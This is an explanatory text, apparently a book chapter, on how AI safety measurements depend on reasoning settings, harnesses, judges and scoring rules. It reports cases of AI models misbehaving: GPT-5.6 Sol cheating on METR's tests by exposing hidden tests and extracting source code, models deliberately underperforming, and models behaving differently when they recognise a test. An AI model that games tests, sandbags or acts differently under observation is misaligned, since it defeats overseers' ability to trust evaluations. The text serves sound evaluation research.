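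### Reasoning settings and harnesses

Many models can reason step by step before they reply, and operators shorten or switch off this reasoning to save time and money. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) shows how much this can matter. He trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. He then tested each copy on new questions with reasoning on and with it off.

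When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model gave harmful advice on 2% of the new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. Kaplan also tested whether it would take opportunities to expand its own resources or role. Compared with a copy trained only on correct advice, it gave the acceptable answer about 1 percentage point less often with reasoning on, which was within the noise, and 30 points less often with reasoning off. Both tests used the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Kaplan created the problem deliberately in one small model, so the gap may be a different size in commercial products. But a company that tested such a model in its default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed it, and could have released the harmful behaviour later by turning reasoning off to cut costs.

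Testers can usually raise a model's score on a capability test by putting in more effort, so those who want the maximum score have to keep trying. They also have to find out why a score is low, because a low score doesn't always show that the model lacks the ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among large AI developers, warns that a model may do badly because it refused to engage with the questions or deliberately underperformed.

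Testers also run models inside a *harness*, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and controls which parts of its earlier work the model sees. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness and 95% with one that its developer designed to manage memory better. If capability means the best result under any elicitation, 95% is the better estimate. But 60% is fairer for comparing the model with others, provided they all used the standard harness.

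Harnesses also affect safety scores. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* compared models on their own with the same models inside agents built for scientific work. Several agents gave in to attacks much more often than the bare model and refused less. This happened in agents that were better at hard science questions than the bare model and in agents that were worse, so a gain in ability doesn't explain it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences even between the API, which most automated tests use, and the ordinary chat window, which most of the public uses, for what OpenAI presents as the same or nearly the same model.

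### When the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is hard to control because it may be present in the test and absent in use, in which case the test can't show what the model would do without it. Researchers mostly detect it when a model writes in its reasoning that the request looks like a test.

These remarks have become more common. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), training aimed only at making a model more capable can increase the rate greatly. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, suspicion appeared in 14% of the hazardous-task episodes for which the model returned its reasoning (397 of 2,762). Across all models combined, the rate ranged from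 4% to 22% depending on the test setting. A broader definition, applied to the same reasoning, gave 16% or 17%, depending on the grading model.

Whether awareness changes what a model does is less clear. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran one open model hundreds of times on each of 55 harmful prompts, which they selected because the model often suspected a test when given them. It refused 34.7% of the time when it voiced no suspicion and 79.8% when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. This difference doesn't show that suspicion caused the refusals, because an obviously dangerous request may prompt both. When the model instead suspected a test of its abilities, it refused 42.6% of the time, so a single figure for awareness would combine two kinds of suspicion with quite different refusal rates.

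Intervening on the model gives somewhat stronger evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. But awareness doesn't always make a model more careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between a model's ability to detect a test and any change in its behaviour. Kaplan found as much drift with his most test-like questions as with the rest, though he couldn't rule out an effect.

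This makes the company's 3% figure a less certain guide to how the assistant will behave after release, and probably a somewhat optimistic one. The company could report how often the assistant's reasoning mentions a test. *Best Practice*, guidance from nine governments and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without its reasoning mentioning it, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

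### Recording the conditions

Better records are the cheapest remedy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, divide what testers should specify into *identity conditions*, which say which system they tested (name, version, architecture, any fine-tuning), and *operational context*, which covers how they ran it (type of access, settings, tools, limits on computation). For the company's assistant, the records might look like this:

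| Record | What it settles | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint name and date of test | Which announced version the company tested | The provider may update the model behind the name |
| Checksum of the weights (a short code that changes if the file does) | Whether the weights are identical | The server, its software and its numerical precision |
| System prompt, filter and settings | How the company configured the product | What users send, and in what words |
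| Grading model, its version and its instructions | Who judged the replies, and by what rule | The grading model's provider may update it too |

The item in the last row can have a large effect on the measured rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that one model, DeepSeek V3, had a harmful-reply rate of anywhere from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on how the grader's instructions were worded.

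A checksum is the strongest entry in the table, but only someone who holds the weights can compute it. If the company rents its model through an API, it has to trust the provider's version name. Even identical weights can give different results. Kaplan's readings for one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances, which is as large as the assistant's harmful-reply rate. The Network notes that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, which can change what it can do.

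Because records can miss a change, the company also needs a way to detect one. It could keep a fixed set of requests and send them to every new version. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple drift statistic for this purpose:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as an answer or a refusal, and *D* is the share of requests whose outcome changes. Suppose next month's assistant also gives 12 harmful replies, but to 12 different requests. The harmful-reply rate is still 3%. With "harmful" and "not harmful" as the outcomes, *D* is 24/400, or 6%, and the company knows which 24 requests to look at.

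The statistic doesn't distinguish an improvement from a deterioration, and it doesn't reflect changes within a category, such as a harmful reply that becomes much more detailed. Random variation also affects it. To measure that variation, Kaplan puts the same questions to an unchanged model twice, which he calls a null test, and treats any difference as noise. He also works out the smallest change his test could reliably detect. With 35 harmful requests, that was between 11 and 23 percentage points, so a small fixed set could easily miss the company's 3% doubling to 6%.

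### Fixing the conditions or optimising them

To compare its assistant with the rival's, the company can give both products the same prompts and settings, or it can look for the prompts and settings that get the best performance from each. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the grading should always be the same for both, but how strictly to standardise the prompts and settings depends on what the comparison is meant to find out, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.

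Fixed conditions are the better choice for propensities and for tracking one product over time. If the company changed its 400 requests whenever it retrained the assistant, it couldn't separate the effect of the training from that of the new requests. But the comparison holds only under those conditions, and developers may eventually train on the fixed requests, deliberately or not.

For capabilities and worst cases, fixed conditions can be seriously misleading, because an attacker won't choose a prompt for being fair to both products. But optimising the prompts for each product can also make the comparison unequal. A team that spends a month on its own model and an afternoon on the rival's will probably find that its own is more capable. The comparison needs equal effort, or at least a record of how much effort each model received. It also needs fresh test items, because prompts tuned on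 a set of questions may work unusually well on them. As a starting point, the Network suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final result. The company would tune its attacks on most of its 400 requests and report the success rate on the remaining 80 to 120.

The remaining remedy is to name the test conditions in the attribute. Instead of "tendency to give harmful replies", the company could write "share of replies with a correct and specific step towards injuring somebody, for the March version with its filter on and reasoning at the default setting, on single requests in English, three-quarters of them plain and a quarter within a story". That is too long for a website, but a tester who gets 6% next year can compare it with the description of their own test and see what differs.

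### Is there one attribute or many?

A sceptic could say that this long description undermines the attribute it is meant to define. If the rate of harmful replies changes with the phrasing, the reasoning setting and the software, perhaps the assistant has no tendency to give such replies, only many different rates, each for a particular set of conditions.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance vary less within a family of models than between families, even over several generations. This suggests that a developer's approach to safety training leaves a recognisable pattern. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose only from 6.62% to 8.61% between Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, while compliance with harmful requests stayed below 0.12%. These figures come from one dataset and a few open models, and the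 jump between two versions of Claude Opus shows that a family can also change abruptly.

Besides asking the model questions, Kaplan read traits directly from its internal activity. These readings moved steadily as the share of harmful training answers grew, even in copies whose replies looked normal with reasoning on. So the training had changed something in the weights that reasoning mostly kept out of the answers. One could call that change the stable attribute and treat the replies as its effects under different conditions. But outside testers usually can't take such readings, and the replies are what reach the public.

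A steel rod also has a different length at each temperature, but engineers can still speak of "the length" because a known law relates length to temperature. AI testers have no such law for wording or harnesses, but they can measure how much each condition changes the result. If the company rewords its requests in several ways and the rate stays between 2% and 4%, it can reasonably leave the exact wording out of its description. If switching off reasoning raises the rate to 15%, the description has to include the reasoning setting, and the reported rate doesn't apply to an operator who changes it.

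## Base measures and the requirement of functional independence

To turn the attribute "share of replies with a correct and specific step towards injuring somebody" into a count of 12 harmful replies, the company has to choose the test items, decide how many times to send each one, write a scoring rule and pick a judge to apply it. Changing any part of this measurement method creates a different base measure, even if the company keeps the old name.

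### From replies to a count

Suppose the company sends request *i* for the *j*-th time and gets the reply *y*ᵢⱼ. The scoring rule *s* gives the reply a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if it isn't. With 400 requests and one trial each, the base measure is

$$X = \sum_{i=1}^{400} s(y_{i1}) = 12$$

With several trials, the company also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose it sends each request five times. Ten requests draw a harmful reply every time, 20 draw one only once, and the other 370 never do. That makes 70 harmful replies out of 2,000, or 3.5%. If a request fails only when most of its replies are harmful, 10 of the 400 fail (2.5%). If one harmful reply is enough, 30 fail (7.5%), and the assistant doesn't meet the company's 5% criterion.

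The judge can be a person, an ordinary program or a language model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and scored each benchmark with the judge its developers prescribe. Two benchmarks use string matching, in which a program looks for set phrases such as "I cannot help". Three use a general language model, and the other three use models trained specially for scoring.

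String matching takes little compute and always gives the same reply the same label, but it might count "I cannot help worrying about you, but here is the recipe" as a refusal. A person would notice the recipe but would take much longer to grade 400 replies. A language model is fast and usually detects the recipe too, but nobody can fully inspect the rule it follows.

The choice of judge may also affect which benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues grouped benchmarks by how similarly models performed on them. AdvBench and HarmBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet AdvBench was grouped with a health benchmark, Health-ORSC. The researchers call the attribute behind this group "contextual harm". But AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two benchmarks that use string matching, so the shared judge could explain part of the resemblance.

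A scoring rule also has to specify how to count failed attempts and unusable output. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, and one model produced usable output on only 38.7% of the benchmark's items. The usual score ignores the unusable output, so Wang and colleagues also calculated the score with all of it counted as safe and with all of it counted as successful attacks.

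### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had a much larger problem of this kind in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The horizon is not how long the model can keep running, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. It is a derived measure, which METR calculates from the model's successes and failures on a set of software tasks.

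METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

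| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

All three values come from the same model and the same attempts. METR doesn't regard any of them as robust, partly because the tests become unreliable for such long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. An earlier test put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so Sol looks less capable than Mythos Preview under the standard rule and far more capable if cheating counts as success.

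Scoring cheating as failure measures what the model solves within the rules, but it may underrate the model, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Scoring it as success measures how well the model can obtain a pass by any means. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR's standard rule seems the best for comparing models, provided that testers are equally good at catching each model's cheating. Otherwise, a model that hides its cheating better will get a longer horizon. For its overall judgement, METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

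### What functional independence means

ISO/IEC/IEEE's definition of a base measure has a note saying that a base measure "is functionally independent of other measures". ISO/IEC's 2014 vocabulary for information security has the same note, and IADC's *Base Measure*, an entry in a drilling industry lexicon, reproduces it. The 15939 standard doesn't define "functionally independent", but it bases its definition of a base measure on the metrologists' "base quantity".

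Metrologists choose a set of base quantities by convention so that, in the words of JCGM's *base quantity*, "no subset quantity can be expressed in terms of the others". Length and time are base quantities, but speed is not, because it is length divided by time. IUPAC's *base quantity* (2025) still gives a 1986 definition that uses the words "functionally independent".

The metrologists' version is clearer about what a quantity must be independent of. Taken literally, the ISO/IEC/IEEE note would rule out every base measure in the running example. For example, the company can calculate the 12 harmful replies by multiplying a 3% harmful-reply rate by 400 requests, so that count is not independent of all other measures. The sensible reading is that a team should choose a set of base measures and check that it can't compute any of them from the rest.

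The choice of base measures is partly a convention. Metrologists could have started from speed and time and derived length. Similarly, a company can use the count of either refusals or harmful replies as a base measure, but not both if one determines the other. Counts are acceptable as base measures, since JCGM notes that the number of entities can be a base quantity in any system.

The software quality series is looser because ISO/IEC 25021 allows a quality measure element to include a mathematical transformation. A team that follows it could arguably start from a number that someone has already processed.

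AI testers also use the word "independent" in two other ways. *Statistical independence* means that knowing the value of one measure gives no information about another, for instance across a group of models. *Independence of the instrument* means that the judge's labels depend only on the attribute being measured and not on, say, whether the judge and the assistant come from the same developer. A team can check functional independence by reading the definitions, but it needs results from many models to check statistical independence and a second instrument to check independence of the instrument.

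### One fact or two

Suppose a company tests its assistant on 400 harmful requests, and every reply is either a refusal or a harmful reply. If the company counts 12 harmful replies, it can get the number of refusals, 388, by subtracting 12 from 400. It would therefore be reporting the same result twice if it wrote, "Our assistant refused 388 harmful requests and gave only 12 harmful replies."

Counting the same result twice can change which product wins a comparison. Suppose a company's assistant handles 97% of harmful requests and 91% of harmless ones correctly, while a competitor's handles 91% and 97%. Both average 94%. If a scorecard lists "refuses harmful requests" and "avoids harmful replies" as separate items, it counts the harmful-request result twice, so the company's average rises to 95% and the competitor's falls to 93%.

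Real replies often fit neither category. Suppose the assistant refused 300 of the 400 harmful requests, answered 88 with harmless safety advice and gave 12 harmful replies. The 300 can't be calculated from the 12, so both counts can be base measures. The 88 can't be a third, because it equals 400 minus the other two counts. In general, sorting a fixed number of replies into *k* categories gives *k* − 1 functionally independent counts. Whether the counts of refusals and harmful replies are independent therefore depends on whether the scoring rule allows a third category.

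The same thing happens with the scores that researchers use for detectors. If every reply is either a refusal or an answer, the company can treat its assistant as a detector of harmful requests, with a refusal as the alarm:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 388 | 12 |
| Harmless requests | 36 | 364 |

*Precision* is the share of refusals that were justified, *recall* is the share of harmful requests that the assistant refused, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

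$$\text{precision} = \frac{388}{388+36} = 91.5\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{388}{388+12} = 97\%$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 388}{2 \times 388 + 36 + 12} = 94.2\%$$

The good scores for precision, recall and F1 all come from the same four counts. Because the company fixed the number of requests of each kind at 400, only two of those counts could vary. A reader who knows the counts of 12 and 36 learns nothing more from the three scores.

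F1 alone can also make a useless detector look good. An assistant that refused everything would score 66.7%. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of agents' actions are safe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe ones and F1 has no term for correct clearances. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing all four counts, which readers can use to calculate F1 but can't recover from it.

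### Measures that rise and fall together

The assistant's 12 harmful replies and 36 refusals of harmless requests are functionally independent, because they come from different requests. But counts like these are closely related across many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Both measures are therefore worth keeping, since a company that improves one may well make the other worse.

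Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a single capability score. Finally, they correlated the models' capability ranks with their ranks on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer:

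| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives replies that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists attacks written by people | −0.31 |
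| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

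A high correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark wrong. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits the public. The problem arises when a developer trains a larger model and credits the improvement to its safety work. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either.

In one case, the correlation came from the formula itself. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence and *p*(*c*) is how often it is right at that confidence, the score has two parts:

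$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(c)(1-p(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

A model that is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The calibration part of the Brier score is therefore zero for both. The other part is 0.0475 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model scores about five times better. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while the square root of the calibration part alone had a correlation of 0.20. A report that presents accuracy and the Brier score as separate findings is therefore partly reporting accuracy twice.

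Later studies mostly support the general picture. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten capability benchmarks, so summarising capability in one number seems reasonable. But for safety, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safe behaviour in tests of what models tend to do.

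The individual correlations are less dependable. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between general knowledge and balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records. The correlation between general knowledge and the share of safe records that the model cleared was only 0.16, down from 0.85 when they had tested just nine models.

They also found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so newer models could well change some of the values in their table. The link between the Brier score and accuracy is less likely to change, because it follows from the definition.

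### When a model is the judge

When a language model grades the replies, the measuring instrument is itself a trained model. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) uses the term *learned measurement function* for a trained model whose output people treat as a measurement. The designers of a thermometer decide how the expansion of a liquid translates into degrees, but a trained model learns its translation from data, and several different translations may fit the data equally well.

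To demonstrate this, Žliobaitė trained two simple models to infer temperature from readings in a public air-quality dataset. The models used partly different sensors, and both were trained on an earlier period and applied to a later one. They had similar average errors, confidence calibration and sensitivity to input noise. Yet the gap between their temperature estimates changed systematically with the real temperature. Swapping one model for the other would therefore have changed the measurement, even though they were interchangeable by the usual checks.

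She therefore proposes a further requirement, *measurement stability*. Any two legitimate versions of the instrument, *m*₁ and *m*₂, should agree on the same observation *o* in every context *c* where the quantity itself is unchanged:

$$m_1(o,c) \approx m_2(o,c)$$

No test of a single model can establish this. The demonstration is small, and she chose the sensors to illustrate the point. Her evidence also doesn't cover judges of harmful replies, but the problem is probably worse there because harmfulness, unlike temperature, has no reference value.

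*MHSafeEval* (2026) tests AI mental health counsellors. It had two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, label the same replies from eight counsellors as harmful or not. The judges agreed on 41% to 62% of the replies, depending on the counsellor, and for five of the eight their agreement was no better than chance. The researchers attribute the disagreement to real differences between the counsellors, which might explain why agreement varied from one counsellor to another, but not why two judges labelled the same reply differently. With so little agreement, the count of harmful replies depends heavily on which judge labels them.

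The MHSafeEval researchers looked for signs that either judge favoured its own family of models and saw none. Such favouritism is hard to isolate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) distinguishes a judge's preference for its own output from a preference for related models, and both from the possibility that the preferred output is better.

*GAUGE* (2026) compares two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on a seven-point scale. The Claude judge gave higher scores than the GPT judge, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for agents built on Claude than for other agents. General leniency would raise all of the Claude judge's scores alike, and better agents would score higher with both judges, so neither explains the extra 0.75 points. The Claude judge could be favoring Claude agents, or the GPT judge could be scoring them too low. The judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order (a correlation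 of 0.92), so the bias matters little for choosing the best agent, but it matters more when a company compares a score with a fixed threshold.

Other results are mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers, but the size of the effect depended on how the researchers measured it. One GPT model, Terra, scored its own answers more harshly than other judges did but still ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. *CAREBench* (2026), on child safety, found no strong pattern of favouritism except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Of the judges, Gemini also agreed least with human graders.

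Even a judge without favouritism can share the assistant's blind spots. If a model lacks the information that two cleaning products produce a toxic gas when mixed, an assistant built on it may recommend mixing them, and a judge built on it may pass the reply. The company would then undercount harmful replies, while the judge would look consistent. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a conflict of interest when a model, or one closely related to it, grades the model's safety-filtered versions. Testers can partly correct a count for a judge's known errors, but to find errors of this kind they need people, or at least an unrelated model, to check a sample.

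Anthropic faced a version of this problem in September 2026, when it used its own models to produce ratings for its R&D Automation Index, which measures how far AI has taken over the company's research and development. Using models is practical because the work is confidential and people could probably rate only a small part of it. But a rise in the index could mean that AI is doing more of the work, or that a newer rating model rates related models more generously. To tell the difference, a reader would want to see the same rating model applied to old and new work, and some ratings by people.

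A testing organisation may still lack independence even if it uses an unrelated judge. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### How strict to be

The company already meets the requirement of functional independence, because it can't compute any of its four base measures (the two totals of 400, the 12 harmful replies and the 36 refusals) from the other three. Any team that keeps a label for each reply can also meet the requirement.

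Functional independence is harder to achieve when one label depends on another. METR can't count a success until it has decided whether the model cheated. It can still record "passed the tests" and "cheated" as separate base measures and derive the number of honest successes from them, then recalculate the result if the rule changes. Nobody can separate the inputs this way when a language model reads a whole reply and returns the word "harmful". That label might combine the accuracy of the chemistry, the tone and the presence of an apology in unknown proportions. A team can therefore achieve strict functional independence for the counts it writes down, but it can't verify it for everything that goes into them.

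A team that relaxes the requirement can easily mistake one event for several. Suppose the company detects refusals by string matching, counts every other reply to a harmful request as harmful, and then retrains its assistant, which starts to say "That's not something I'll do". The program misses the new phrase, so recorded refusals fall, recorded harmful replies rise and F1 drops. A manager sees three alarming results with one trivial cause. Someone can find the mistake in an afternoon by checking the replies and their labels, but nobody can find it if the company has kept only the F1 score.

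## Derived measures and the rules for combining numbers

A company that keeps the label on every reply can calculate many derived measures from those labels. Each measure needs a measurement function, and the choice of function can change which of two products looks safer, even when everyone accepts the counts. Most functions in AI safety are ratios, weighted sums, products, maxima or a mixture of these.

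The choice of denominator can change how two agents compare. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, gives two versions of the rate at which a human supervisor has to intervene, one per task and one per step. Suppose a booking agent needs 10 interventions in 100 tasks of 10 steps each, and a coding agent needs 20 in 100 tasks of 50 steps each. The coding agent needs twice as many interventions per task (0.2 against 0.1) but fewer per step (0.004 against 0.01).

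An average over categories is a weighted sum, even if nobody chose the weights. For example, the rival's overall harmful-reply rate of 2% counts plain requests three times as heavily as requests within a story, only because the company sent three times as many plain requests.

Products combine the probability of a harm with its size, or the probabilities of successive events. If one factor is ten times too high, the product is too. A maximum keeps only the worst value, so a company can't lower it by improving anything else.

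### What each scale permits

Whether a function makes sense also depends on the scale of the numbers that go into it. Perrier sets out the four types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens described. Each type allows certain changes to the numbers that leave their meaning intact, and a summary is only trustworthy if it survives those changes:

| Scale | Permitted change | Summaries that survive | Perrier's example |
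|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps categories distinct | Counts, most common category | Type of model architecture |
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves the order | Median, maximum, share above a level | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Comparisons of means and of differences | Capability score from a psychological-testing formula |
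| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Ratios, percentage changes | Training time, energy use |

Severity grades are usually ordinal. Suppose a grader uses the levels 1, 3 and 5, where 5 is the worst. Model A gives three harmful replies at levels 1, 1 and 5, and model B gives three at level 3. Model A has the lower mean. But the grader knows only that 5 is worse than 3 and 3 is worse than 1, so the labels could just as well be 1, 2 and 10:

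| | Original labels | Mean | New labels | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1, 5 | 2.33 | 1, 1, 10 | 4 |
| Model B | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

The replies and their order are the same, but model B now has the lower mean. Under both sets of labels, model A has the lower median and model B has the lower maximum. Those results are dependable, but a company still has to decide whether it cares more about the typical harmful reply or the worst one.

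One model's mean is lower than the other's under any relabelling if it has no more replies at or above each level and fewer at or above at least one. Perrier mentions this condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, as a possible basis for comparing AI systems. The condition does not hold here because model A has fewer replies at the middle level or above (one against three) but more at the top level (one against none).

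Values on an interval scale can be averaged, but it isn't valid to say that one is twice another. In the formula that Stewart and colleagues used, the probability of passing an item depends on θ − b, where θ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse and b is the item's difficulty. Adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves the predictions unchanged. A model that scores 2 therefore doesn't have twice the tendency of one that scores 1, since the scores could equally be 12 and 11.

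A harmful-reply rate is a ratio-scale measure of how often harmful replies occur, but not necessarily a ratio-scale measure of danger. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about toxicity scores, where a fall from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

### Putting numbers on severity

Most safety benchmarks avoid the problem by not grading severity. Of Yu and colleagues' 210 benchmarks, 79% mainly or entirely use the proportion of passes and failures, which gives a rude joke the same weight as instructions for a nerve agent. Only 36 grade severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades.

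Yu and colleagues recommend taking severity scales from earlier research, regulations or a professional field. Examples include the Common Vulnerability Scoring System in cybersecurity and the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine. They also want benchmark developers to state whether the steps between levels are equal, whether they grow by a power law, or whether the top level marks a catastrophe.

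A company can also choose the numbers openly. It might decide that one reply at the top level is as bad as ten at the bottom, and set the levels in between the same way. Each label then has a number for how bad the reply is, and the company can average these numbers. Experts can supply the values, as they did for Yu and colleagues' own small benchmark on teenagers' mental health. The average depends on a value judgement, but readers can see that judgement and recalculate the result with their own.

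### Frequency times severity

The usual way to combine how often a system fails with how badly is to multiply them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this for AI agents. A language model checks each task for violations *v* of set constraints, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and grades them. A low violation gets a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts, and its weight is *w*. The scores are

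$$S_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[v_i=\varnothing] \qquad\qquad S_{\text{harm}} = 1-\mathbb{E}[w_i \mid v_i\neq\varnothing]$$

$$\text{safety} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

Compliance, *S*comp, is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity, *S*harm, is 1 minus the average weight of the violating tasks, so despite its name, a higher score means less harm. Lassiter and Bent reproduce both measures and list the product (1 − *S*comp)(1 − *S*harm) separately as "risk". They also list a policy violation rate, which gives no information beyond compliance if the policy and the constraints are the same.

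The chat assistants show how this works. Suppose the harmful replies have these invented grades:

| | Company's assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies out of 400 | 12 (10 low, 1 medium, 1 high) | 8 (all medium) |
| Compliance | 97% | 98% |
| Average weight of a violation | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Risk | 0.03 × 0.33 = 0.01 | 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 |

The two products have the same risk, although only the company's assistant gave a reply of the worst kind. The tie depends on the weights, which make four low violations equal to one high one. With weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 1, which rank the violations in the same order, the company's risk would be 0.004 and the rival's 0.002. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices of measures and combination rules are subjective.

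The harm severity score can also fall when a product improves. If the company prevents the 10 low-severity violations, the average weight of the remaining two is 0.75, and harm severity drops from 0.67 to 0.25. Risk falls from 0.01 to 0.00375, which correctly shows an improvement. Harm severity is therefore useful only alongside the number of violations.

Rabanser and colleagues found that the most recent leading models committed markedly fewer violations than older ones on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Most violations were of low or medium severity, but the researchers warn that even a rare severe one can do great harm.

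A flawed function can also spread from one publication to another. Lassiter and Bent print a formula for outcome consistency, which is meant to measure whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, the formula divides the sample variance of its results by *p*(1 − *p*), subtracts the answer from 1, and averages these scores over all the tasks. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

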